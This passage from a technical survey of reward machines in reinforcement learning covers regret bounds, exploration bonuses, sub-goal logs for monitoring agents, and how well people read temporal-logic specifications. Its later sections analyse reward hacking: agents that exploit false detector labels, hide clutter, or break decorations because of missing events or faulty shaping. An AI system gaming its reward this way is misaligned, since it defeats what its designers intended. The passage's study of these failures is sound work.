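$D$ is the diameter of the cross-product, meaning the expected number of steps between the two pairs that are hardest to connect, using the quickest policy. $E$ is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. A more refined way of estimating the probabilities gives tighter bounds for both kinds of algorithm:

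$$D\sqrt{|U|\,|S|\,|A|\,K''\,T} \qquad \text{against} \qquad D\sqrt{\bigl(|S|\,|A|\,K + |U|\,E\,K'\bigr)\,T}$$

$K$, $K'$ and $K''$ are the largest numbers of possible next states for the environment, the machine and the cross-product.

One example is the patrol of A, B, C and D on a slippery grid of 400 squares with four actions. The machine has four states, one label matters in each state, and each action can lead to any of three squares. Leaving out the common factor $D\sqrt{T}$, the simpler bounds are 3,200 without the machine and about 800 with it. The refined bounds are about 139 without the machine and 69 with it.

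Since these bounds grow with $\sqrt{T}$, the guaranteed average loss per step shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving the bound therefore gives the same guaranteed average loss in a quarter of the steps. In the refined case, the guaranteed saving in steps is a factor of about four, which is the number of machine states. This matches the intuition behind CRM, where each real step provides one experience per machine state.

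For machines with deterministic transitions, Bourel and colleagues improve the bound further by replacing $D$ with a quantity that reflects how the machine restricts movement through the cross-product. This quantity is always smaller than $D$, and in some problems it is proportional to $D/|U|$.

The guarantees come with several assumptions:

- The numbers of environment states and machine states are finite, which excludes the water world and the robots.
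- The task never ends, and the agent can get from any pair of environment state and machine state to any other. The coffee task fails this condition because a delivery or a broken decoration ends it.
- The agent observes the machine state and gets correct labels, although it doesn't need to know the machine's transition probabilities.
- The main analysis also takes the machine's rewards as known. Bourel and colleagues say that learning them adds only slightly to the regret.

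These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that one algorithm will beat the other on a particular task. They also apply to UCRL-PRM and not to CRM, which learns values without a model and explores with simpler rules. Still, they support the principle of sharing environment data between machine states, and they suggest that the saving should grow with the number of those states, as long as the environment is large enough for learning its transitions to be the main difficulty.

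### Rewarding progress or encouraging exploration

In the chain of points, HRM did well because it rewarded the agent at each stage. The benefit could come from rewarding the right behaviour or simply from rewarding the agent more often. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports an experiment that used neither HRM nor CRM but helps to separate these explanations.

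In one of their environments, MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it must remember which squares were safe. The researchers trained agents with several kinds of memory network on different rewards, with and without exploration bonuses. One of these bonuses, E3B, pays the agent at each step according to how unfamiliar its observation is within the current episode. The table gives average success rates for a network called RetNet, over ten runs of 20 million steps:

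| Reward | No exploration bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Added reward for moving forward along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Added reward for re-entering known squares | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Added penalty for stepping off the path | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The researchers made the reward for re-entering known squares as frequent as the reward for progress, and kept it small enough that the best policy stayed the same. Compared with no bonus, the reward for progress raised the success rate to 0.75, while the reward for re-entering known squares lowered it to 0.07. Success therefore depends heavily on what is rewarded, not just how often. HRM's bonuses for completing a transition are much more like the reward for progress, which supports the explanation of its success on the chain.

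The exploration bonus, E3B, alone raised the success rate from 0.16 to 0.56, without anyone having to specify the stages of the task. It helped some networks far more than others, and raised a standard GRU network's success rate only from 0.14 to 0.18. When the agent already had a reward for progress, adding E3B made RetNet perform worse.

The agents in this experiment had to remember their progress, whereas CRM and HRM give the agent the machine state, so the numbers don't apply directly to those methods. The experiment still suggests adding a cross-product baseline with an exploration bonus to the Toronto and York experiments. The baselines there had no bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and part of their difficulty was finding any reward at all. The added baseline would show how much of the advantage of CRM and HRM comes from the structure of the task, and how much an agent could get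 by exploring better.

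## What the machine shows about the agent's current sub-goal

Besides speeding up learning, a reward machine can help people follow what a running agent is doing. Someone watching an agent in the office can learn its task from the machine and the stage it has reached from the machine's current state. Whether they can also tell which sub-goal the agent is pursuing depends on the learning method.

### What each method exposes

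| Method | Task | Stage | Current sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-product baseline | the machine | machine state | not stated |
| CRM and QRM | the machine | machine state | not stated |
| HRM | the machine | machine state | the transition the agent has chosen |
| Options in a hierarchy of reward machines | the set of machines | running machine, its state and the unfinished calls | the chosen option at each level |

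A reward machine shows the task and the current stage whichever method trained the agent. The only input it needs to update its state is the events, so a program can run it alongside an agent that learned without it, or on a recording after the episode.

CRM changes the agent's training data but gives an observer no extra information. Its policy outputs only actions, with no label for the sub-goal. At the start of the coffee-and-mail task, these actions may lead to the coffee from some squares and to the mail from others, as with QRM. On a square where the same move is best for both, there may be no fact about which item the agent is pursuing.

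With HRM, the current sub-goal is specifically the transition that the running option gets a bonus for completing. The high-level policy chooses this transition explicitly, so a program can print it before the agent moves.

The difference between CRM and HRM matters most where the machine branches. In the chain of points from B to F, each machine state has only one useful transition, so an observer can guess a competent CRM agent's sub-goal from the machine state alone.

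Hierarchies of reward machines show the agent's stage in the task at several levels, but the stack of unfinished calls can omit the current sub-goal. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' formal definition, a call goes onto the stack only when an event satisfies the called machine's first condition. At the start of the book task, the stack is therefore empty even if the agent has already chosen "make paper" and is walking towards the first ingredient. An observer has to look at the agent's chosen options to find the sub-goal.

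### A log from the coffee-and-mail task

Suppose the agent has to bring coffee and mail to the office, and the squares have coordinates (column, row). The agent starts at (1,1), the mail is at (3,2), the coffee is at (5,1) and the office is at (5,2). There are no walls or decorations nearby. The machine starts in $u_0$, and an HRM agent chooses the option "get coffee first". Its log might look like this:

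| Step | Square reached | Event | Machine state after the step | Option running during the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1) | none | $u_0$ (neither) | get coffee first |
| 2 | (3,1) | none | $u_0$ | get coffee first |
| 3 | (3,2) | mail | $u_2$ (mail) | get coffee first |
| 4 | (4,2) | none | $u_2$ | get coffee when holding mail |
| 5 | (5,2) | office | $u_2$ | get coffee when holding mail |
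| 6 | (5,1) | coffee | $u_3$ (both) | get coffee when holding mail |
| 7 | (5,2) | office | terminal, reward 1 | go to the office |

The moves in steps 1 and 2 both bring the agent closer to the coffee and to the mail. The agent's square and the machine state show that it has collected nothing and that either item would count as progress, but only the last column shows that it has chosen the coffee.

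**Step 3.** The agent picks up the mail although its option was for coffee. The machine moves to $u_2$ instead of $u_1$, which ends the option, and the agent chooses again. The inspector can tell that the agent triggered a different transition from the one it had chosen, but not why. The agent may have taken a random exploratory action, slipped on the floor, or followed a badly trained option. A more useful log would also record the action the agent selected and whether it was exploratory.

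At steps 4 and 5, the agent has the mail and only coffee leads to a new stage, so an inspector could make a good guess at the sub-goal without the last column. The machine state also shows that a delivery wouldn't count yet when the agent enters the office at step 5, which someone watching only its position might mistake for an attempt to deliver. The log doesn't show why the agent went through the office instead of taking the equally short route through (4,1).

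In steps 6 and 7, the agent collects the coffee and returns to the office. It is on the same square as at step 5, but this time the machine gives the reward.

Without the option column, this episode would look like a well-executed plan to get the mail first. It took seven steps, the fewest possible for the errand, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is about 0.53. But the agent had chosen to get the coffee first, which would have taken at least nine steps and returned at most 0.43. An accident corrected this poor choice, so we couldn't detect it from the return alone.

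One episode is weak evidence of whether the agent usually makes this mistake. Over many episodes, a program can count how often each option triggers its own transition and how often it triggers another. A low success rate for an option would show which part of the policy needs attention.

For a CRM agent, a program can get some of the same information by running the policy forward in a simulator from a copy of the current situation. If the simulated agent reaches the mail first in 95 of 100 runs, reaching the mail is a useful prediction of the agent's next event, but not a sub-goal the agent has chosen. The same test is worth running on HRM, because it checks whether an option does what it is named for.

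### Why the named sub-goal can mislead

An option's name describes what the program rewards it for, not what it has learned. At the start of training, an agent running the option "get coffee first" moves more or less at random, but the log shows the same name as it does for an expert agent. If the agent gets stuck in a corner, the option keeps running and the log still shows "get coffee first" at every step.

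The policy inside each option is as hard to inspect as any other policy. If it is a neural network, the log doesn't show which features of the scene it responds to or how it would act in an unfamiliar room. Knowing the sub-goal narrows down what the agent is likely to do next, but it doesn't explain the individual actions.

The designer also chooses the available sub-goals. If the machine has a single event for coffee, the log can't show which of two coffee stations the agent is heading for. And if the designer left decorations out of the machine, the log wouldn't show that the agent had broken one.

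The log is also only as accurate as the event detector. If the detector mistook an empty tray for the mail at step 3, the table would look the same, but the agent would be carrying nothing. Parac, Ardon and colleagues assign a probability to each machine state, which a log could use to show this uncertainty, for example as a 70% chance that the agent has the mail and a 30% chance that it has neither item.

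### Explaining and monitoring an agent

Researchers often describe reward machines as interpretable. Krug and Neider write that a machine learned by LSRM gives the user "a step for step explanation for the task". In their office example, the agent must visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting position, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. A correct machine shows the user that this sequence earns those rewards. Because it explains only the task, it doesn't show why an agent that has visited the first office turns left at the next junction.

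Learned machines are also harder to read than hand-written ones. A person writing a machine can name a state "has coffee", but LSRM produces numbered states and conditions such as $5 \le x < 6$, so the user needs a map to work out that this range of coordinates belongs to a particular office.

A reward machine is more reliable as a monitor, because monitoring depends mainly on the stage of the task. Without access to the agent's policy, a program could raise an alarm when the machine enters a failure state or stays in one state for much longer than usual. With HRM, the program could also report every mismatch between the chosen transition and the one that occurred. These checks are still subject to the event detector's mistakes, and they can't detect harm that the designer didn't include as an event.

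### How well people read formal specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can understand such specifications in *STL* (short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"). They used signal temporal logic, the language that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used inside their event detectors. They also searched for papers that linked temporal logic with interpretability and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

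Their own experiment had 62 participants, including members of the public and people recruited from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's plans, and judged whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a plan that lost. They received a bonus for each correct answer.

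On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 10. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 15, more than the average participant.

Most mistakes were the dangerous kind, where participants failed to recognize that a specification allowed blue to lose. They misjudged more than half of such specifications, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether right or wrong.

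Unfamiliar symbols don't fully explain the low scores. Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications presented as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, so their preferences would have been a misleading guide to accuracy. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) later tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method, in *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*.

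Reading a specification is easier than checking it against every possible plan. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied this easier skill with linear temporal logic. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In several surveys, students and researchers described formulas in English and wrote formulas from English descriptions.

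*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also tested beginners and included a version of the logic for sequences that end, as most episodes in reinforcement learning do. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies. The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Group | Number of people | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
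|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used the logic | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students trained in the finite version, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students trained in the finite version, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Mostly attendees of a research symposium on the finite version | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners assigned a textbook reading | 31 | 48% | 66% |
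| Beginners after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when describing them. This matters for designers who write a task in temporal logic and have a program translate it into a reward machine. The most common writing error in the first study was leaving out "always". In the office, a designer who wanted to forbid breaking decorations might write "not decoration", which applies only to the first moment. A correct translator would then build a machine that lets the agent break decorations from the second moment onwards.

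A machine might make that error easier to spot, because the transition for a broken decoration would be missing from every state after the first. But this is a guess about how people read diagrams. None of these experiments gave participants a reward machine, so they offer no direct evidence that reward machines help people predict an agent's next sub-goal. They do show that a specification can be hard to check even when its meaning is precise and its notation is familiar.

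The follow-up study gives some reason to expect a log to be easier to use than a specification alone. When participants judged whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula, the trained students were wrong 2 to 3% of the time, the symposium group 8%, and beginners 20 to 27%. Checking whether the seven steps in the office followed the rules is a task of this kind. Siu and colleagues propose showing people example runs alongside a specification, though they didn't test the idea.

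Dividing a specification into levels may also help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) compared ordinary formulas with hierarchical ones in a user study about a robot arm sorting blocks. One task was to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. Participants read the hierarchical versions faster and more accurately, although ordinary formulas were adequate for a task with simpler ordering rules.

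This result is encouraging for hierarchies of reward machines, which divide tasks in a similar way. But the participants all had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the researchers excluded people who scored poorly on the objective questions. The study therefore supports hierarchical formulas for readers who already understand temporal logic reasonably well, but it is much weaker evidence that they would help an ordinary user work out what a robot is doing.

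## Shortcuts the agent can still learn

A shortcut is behaviour that earns the reward, or a substitute training signal, without doing the task as the designer intended. Reward machines prevent some shortcuts. Others remain because the designer left out an event, the event detector makes mistakes, or extra rewards meant to speed up learning encourage unintended behaviour.

### What correct labels rule out

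If the labels are correct, an agent can't earn the task's reward by skipping a required stage. In the coffee task, an agent that walks straight to the office gets no reward.

The machine state also stops an agent from collecting the same progress reward repeatedly. Suppose the office is 10 steps from the coffee, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.2, outside the machine, for standing on the coffee square. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that has just reached the coffee can step off the square and back on forever, for a return of $0.2/(1-0.81) = 1.05$. Delivering the coffee returns only $0.2 + 0.9^{10} = 0.55$. If the designer attaches the bonus to the transition from $u_0$ to $u_1$ instead, the agent can earn it only once per episode.

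HRM's bonuses for reaching sub-goals are safe for a different reason, which is that they train only the options. In the drawer task described earlier, the agent can open and close the drawer many times, and the option for opening it earns a bonus each time. But the high-level policy earns no reward for repeating this loop unless the reward machine itself gives one. The options can still be short-sighted, as an earlier section explained.

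All of this depends on the machine describing the whole task and on the labels being right.

### Events missing from the machine

A reward machine doesn't penalise anything its events and reward functions leave out. Suppose the designer of the coffee task forgets to include the decorations. The shortest route crosses one of them and takes 8 steps, and the route around it takes 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 0.48 and 0.39, so the optimal policy breaks the decoration. CRM and HRM don't prevent this because they use the same incomplete machine, and they may learn the damaging route sooner than the baseline.

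Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may fail to penalise some unwanted change in the environment, so that the best policy for the written reward has harmful side effects. More generally, the agent may find unintended ways to maximise its reward. They say that reward machines in general don't solve this problem, though the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that spans many steps. They also cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), who argue that a hand-written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wanted.

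A reward machine can also include an event that captures too little of the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should put everything where it belongs. If it is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, it may hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. A reward machine whose only event is "no clutter visible" would have the same flaw. The robot could trigger the event by hiding things, and the log would show a completed task even though the detector had made no error. Using an event for each item being in its proper place would fix this, but the detector would need information about where each item belongs.

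The same work collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built them, including 16 new first-hand reports. Some of the systems satisfied a training objective as written without doing what the researchers wanted. Because the collection selects for surprises, it can't show how often this happens, but it does support the view that designers shouldn't expect to foresee every loophole.

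The machine's log doesn't record changes that no event describes, so the reward can be high and the stages can look normal even when the environment has changed in these ways. A designer can look for such changes by watching a sample of episodes, or by recording which objects moved or broke and comparing that record with the task.

Once someone has noticed the damage, the reward machine is usually easy to fix. Adding "decoration" to the reward machine for the coffee task requires a transition from each non-terminal state to a terminal one, but no new stages. A full reward machine can also apply a general penalty, such as a small one for every object the agent moves. This may penalize damage that nobody thought to name, but if the penalty is too large, the agent may not open a door that it needs to go through.

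### False labels

In the usual set-up, the program calculates rewards from the detected events, so a false label can produce a false reward. Even a small error rate matters over a long episode. If a detector wrongly reports coffee on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

After a false report, the machine is in $u_1$ and the agent can earn the delivery reward with empty hands.

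An agent can learn to rely on such errors. Suppose it starts next to the office and the real errand takes 30 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the errand returns $0.9^{29} = 0.047$. The agent could instead wait by the office until the detector makes a mistake, then step inside. The value $w$ of waiting satisfies

$$w = 0.9\,(0.01 \times 1 + 0.99\,w)$$

which gives about 0.083. Ignoring false reports during the errand, waiting is the better policy, although the agent never fetches any coffee.

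A repeated detector error is worse than a random one because the agent can rely on it. If the detector always mistakes a certain empty mug for coffee, the agent can learn to visit that mug every time.

### How CRM spreads a wrong label

CRM computes the event label once per step and uses it to update every machine state. Suppose an agent without coffee steps onto a corridor square, and the detector wrongly reports the office. The error is harmless for the cross-product baseline because the office label has no effect in $u_0$. But CRM also updates the entry for $u_1$, where the same label means a completed delivery. With a learning rate of 0.5, that entry rises from 0 to 0.5, so the agent has learned that it can deliver coffee on that square.

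A false label can also mislead CRM without affecting the baseline. If the detector falsely reports coffee while the agent is already carrying some, CRM learns in $u_0$ that the square is a coffee station. The damage from each wrong label depends on how many machine states have a transition for that event. In HRM, one false coffee report can give an undeserved bonus to several options.

However, CRM doesn't increase the proportion of wrong updates. If the errors are random and don't depend on the machine state, about 1% of the updates to each entry are wrong with or without CRM, and tabular learning converges to the same values. Those values are correct for the reward that the faulty detector produces, so an agent might learn to wait by the office. In the short run, detector errors affect CRM more because a single error changes several entries at once, and these changes don't cancel out.

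Unlike the invalid samples in the genetic therapy task, the environment step here is valid and only the label is wrong.

### How much random label noise hurts

A detector may also get worse after training, for instance because a sensor fails. Nodari and Cerutti (2023) tested this in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They used QRM to train ten agents in each of two gridworlds, with perfect labels and correct hand-written machines. They then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps. At each step, with a set probability, the program removed one of the detected events or replaced it with a random one.

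CookieWorld is the environment with the button and cookie described earlier. In SymbolWorld, a symbol in the first room shows the agent which symbol to reach, and an arrow may show which of two other rooms to use. Without noise, agents succeeded in every episode in both worlds.

| Labels altered | Success in CookieWorld | Steps to success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
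| 1% | 98.3% | 36.0 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 36.5 | 99.4% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 37.2 | 99.3% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 39.3 | 98.0% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 41.4 | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 45.0 | 92.9% |

Most altered labels did not make the episode fail. When each label has a 1% chance of being altered, a 36-step episode has about a 30% chance of containing at least one altered label, but fewer than 2% of episodes failed. Many labels have no effect in the current machine state, and later labels can correct some mistakes.

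Agents also failed differently in the two worlds: in CookieWorld they ran out of time, while in SymbolWorld every failure came from reaching the wrong symbol. If the noise alters the first label that names the target, the machine enters the state for a different target. The agent then carries out the wrong task competently, even if every later label is correct. Nodari and Cerutti point out that this requires badly timed noise, which helps to explain why random errors caused so few failures in SymbolWorld. An attacker who could choose when to alter a label would presumably cause many more failures.

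These agents didn't train with the noise, so the experiment measures how fragile a finished policy is. It doesn't test whether agents discover shortcuts when the labels are faulty during training.

### Keeping a belief over machine states

If the labels are uncertain, the program can keep a probability for each machine state, as RM-VLM does. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from the Toronto group, studies this approach and compares three ways of estimating the machine state. The agents receive the true rewards during training but never see the true labels.

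**Naive.** The program takes the detector's best guess at each step and runs the machine on it as if it were correct.

**Independent belief updating (IBU).** The detector gives a probability $P(\sigma)$ for each set of events. The program combines it with the previous belief $b$:

$$b'(u') = \sum_{u,\sigma} b(u)\,P(\sigma)\,\mathbb{1}[\delta_u(u,\sigma) = u']$$

The last factor is 1 if the events would move the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and 0 otherwise.

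In temporal dependency modelling (TDM), a model estimates the probabilities of the machine states directly from the whole history, so it can learn that some errors are correlated.

IBU treats every reading as new evidence. In the gold-mining task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it believes a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. Under IBU, its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ after two digs in the same cell, and 0.97 after ten. The true probability is still 0.3, because every dig in that cell gives the same metal.

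IBU can't withdraw a belief either. Suppose an agent picks up a mug that has a 50% chance of containing coffee, then looks inside and finds it empty. The belief in $u_1$ should fall to 0, but in the reward machine for this task, no event leads from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, so the update leaves the belief at 0.5.

These errors produced distinct shortcuts:

| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
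| Gold mining | digs up pyrite from a nearby cell and heads for the depot | digs in the same cells repeatedly | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside and leaves the chores undone | enters and does the chores |

In the traffic task, the agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is usually red less than half the time. The naive method therefore registers no violation, and the agent receives the penalty for running a red light only when it gets home.

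In the kitchen task, each of three chores has a one in three chance of being done already, and the agent can't check from outside the kitchen. IBU treats each step outside as another chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, it gives each chore a probability of $1 - (2/3)^{10} \approx 0.98$ of being done, or about 0.95 for all three. The real chance that all three are done is 1 in 27, or about 4%.

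The rewards were correct, but the faulty belief made unfinished work look finished, and the policies acted on it. A policy that also has access to the full history could in principle ignore the bad estimate. Although Li and colleagues prove that the choice of event model doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, it did change what the agents learned in these experiments.

TDM did about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments, averaged over eight runs. Agents that had memory but did not use the reward machine learned little in any of them. The machine's structure is therefore still useful when labels are uncertain, provided the belief is sound. In the fourth environment, where a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named color, all three estimators led to good policies. Most of the uncertainty there was about whether the car was close enough to a pillar, and the agent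 could resolve it by driving closer.

TDM's main drawback is that it needs labelled training data. In the three environments with neural networks, the models learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the true events and machine states. The data ranged from about 103,000 steps for the traffic light to 3.7 million for the colored pillars. Each model is also specific to one reward machine. Li and colleagues warn that the agent could perform badly if an important transition is rare and the data contain too few examples of it.

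It is also unclear how best to combine beliefs with CRM. The neural-network policies in these experiments used PPO, which can't readily use relabelled steps. An off-policy method could use them, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a program would have to choose a few to relabel with, as programs do with clock values in timed reward machines.

### Which errors repeat

A simple method can be good enough if the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. For example, a designer could require two detections in a row before the machine changes state. A detector with a 1% false-report rate would then cause a false transition in about 1% of 100-step episodes instead of 63%. But requiring a second detection doesn't help if the detector repeats its error on the next step.

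Camera-based detectors are likely to repeat their mistakes, because successive frames look alike. If the vision model in Parac and Ardon's robot experiments misclassifies a half-open window in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next. An agent that treats these frames as independent evidence could become almost certain of something false.

The sign of this problem is a belief that keeps rising while the agent does nothing new. A more direct test is to compare the estimated machine state with the true one on a few hundred hand-labelled steps. These steps should come from the trained policy, because random behaviour may rarely visit the places where a trained agent exploits an error.

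### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Noise is harder to handle when the program also has to learn the machine, because an ordinary search would add states and transitions to explain wrong labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called PROB-IRM. It samples event sequences from the detector's probabilities, and a logic-based program then searches for a machine that balances simplicity against how many samples it explains. As in ISA, the program learns a new machine when the agent's episodes no longer fit the current one.

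PROB-IRM describes noise by the probability that an event really happened, given that the sensor reported it. This can be much lower than the sensor's accuracy. Suppose coffee is true on 1 step in 100, and the sensor is right 99% of the time both when coffee is there and when it isn't. Then

$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = 0.5$$

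Half of the sensor's coffee reports are false because steps without coffee far outnumber steps with it. For 90% of the reports to be true, the sensor would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

The experiments used random office maps and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. At first, only the sensors for the task's first event or events were noisy. PROB-IRM often performed as well as agents with correct hand-written machines after a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest setting for coffee and mail, and the two noisiest settings for visiting A, B, C and D in order.

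When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, runs at 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues found a practical limit of about 0.75, below which training time increased rapidly. They also tried a simple alternative that accepts an event as true if its probability exceeds a threshold. With a probability of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 made learning impossible.

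*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends PROB-IRM to neural-network policies trained with PPO and to continuous environments. It reports that the method still performs comparably to agents with hand-written machines, and better than a recurrent PPO agent that has to remember the history itself.

These results are strong when sensor errors are independent, which PROB-IRM assumes because it updates its belief with the same formula as IBU. The 2024 version also assumes that the program knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. Neither assumption would hold for a camera that always mistakes the same empty mug for coffee and also judges whether the delivery succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) addresses a separate problem,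 noise in the reward values.

### Extra reward for progress

Reward shaping adds training rewards to help an agent that would otherwise have to wait until the end of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns a number called a potential, $\Phi$, to each state, and every step then earns an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

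Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials automatically from a simple reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any event happen in one step. For the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the best event in $u_1$ is reaching the office, which has a value of 1. The best event in $u_0$ is reaching coffee, which leads to $u_1$ and so has a value of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The potential is minus this value:

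$$\Phi(u_0) = -0.9, \qquad \Phi(u_1) = -1, \qquad \Phi(\text{terminal}) = 0$$

This gives the following rewards:

| Step | Machine's reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $u_0$ | 0 | $0.9(-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ | 0.09 |
| Get coffee | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 0.9 = 0$ | 0 |
| Break a decoration in $u_0$ | 0 | $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$ | 0.9 |
| Stay in $u_1$ | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 1 = 0.1$ | 0.1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | $0 + 1 = 1$ | 2 |
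| Break a decoration in $u_1$ | 0 | $0 + 1 = 1$ | 1 |

The agent earns slightly more per step after it has coffee, which encourages it to make progress. But in the table it also gets 0.9 for breaking a decoration, which looks alarming. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they can't fix this by giving success and failure different potentials, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

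The guarantee holds because the extra rewards cancel out over an episode. If the agent starts in $u_0$ and the machine is in $u_T$ after $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$$

The first term is 0 if the episode ends in a terminal state and shrinks to 0 if the episode never ends, so the total is 0.9 in both cases and every policy gains the same amount. Breaking a decoration on the first step and wandering around forever both return 0.9. Delivering the coffee on step 2, the soonest possible, returns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which is the true return of 0.9 plus the added 0.9.

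Early in training, the immediate reward of 0.9 can still mislead the agent. If all values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, breaking a decoration raises that step's value to 0.45, while an ordinary step's value rises to only 0.045. A greedy agent would then prefer the decoration until it had learned more about the alternatives. The starting value of 2 in the Toronto experiments avoids this because breaking a decoration then lowers that step's value to 1.45.

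### How a time limit can break the guarantee

Most training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the limit is 10 steps and the program treats the cut-off as the end of the task, with no value for what might follow. If it doesn't also reset the potential to 0 on the last step, the extra rewards no longer add up to the same total. An agent that wanders without coffee gets

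$$0.9 - 0.9^{10} \times 0.9 = 0.586$$

| Behaviour | Shaped return with no time limit | Shaped return with the faulty 10-step cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver on step 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Deliver on step 10 | 1.287 | 1.287 |
| Break a decoration at once | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Never get coffee or break anything | 0.9 | 0.586 |
| Get coffee but never deliver it | 0.9 | 0.551 |

The last three behaviours all have a true return of 0, but the faulty program ranks breaking a decoration first. It also ranks getting the coffee and running out of time below never finding any coffee.

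This can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose an agent can either break a decoration immediately or try to deliver the coffee, and an attempt succeeds on step 10 with probability $p$ or runs out of time while the agent is holding the coffee. The attempt is worth $0.551 + 0.736\,p$, which is more than the 0.9 for breaking a decoration only if $p$ is above about 0.47. An agent that would succeed 40% of the time therefore learns to break a decoration, although trying to deliver the coffee is better under the real reward.

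When the agent learns this shortcut, episodes get shorter and the shaped return rises while the machine's own reward stays near 0, so any training log should show the two returns separately. One simple fix is to set the potential to 0 on the last step, which restores the total of 0.9. Another is to treat the cut-off as an interruption and add the estimated value of the next state, as on any other step.

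### What shaping did in the experiments

In the office and the Minecraft-like gridworld, shaping helped both tabular Q-learning and CRM. It added only 0.2 seconds to CRM's running time on the single office task. In the water world, it made every method worse when the agent learned all ten tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that shaping doesn't help in continuous domains but don't explain why. The shaped values may be harder for a neural network to learn, although shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

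Shaping also made HRM worse in the office, and the group says it is not certain why. One likely reason is that an option ends before the task does. The "get coffee" option stops in $u_1$, where the potential is −1 instead of 0. If the options train on the shaped reward, as their definition implies, an option that takes $k$ steps to reach coffee and earns a bonus of $r^+$ has a value of

$$0.9 + (r^+ - 0.9) \times 0.9^{k-1}$$

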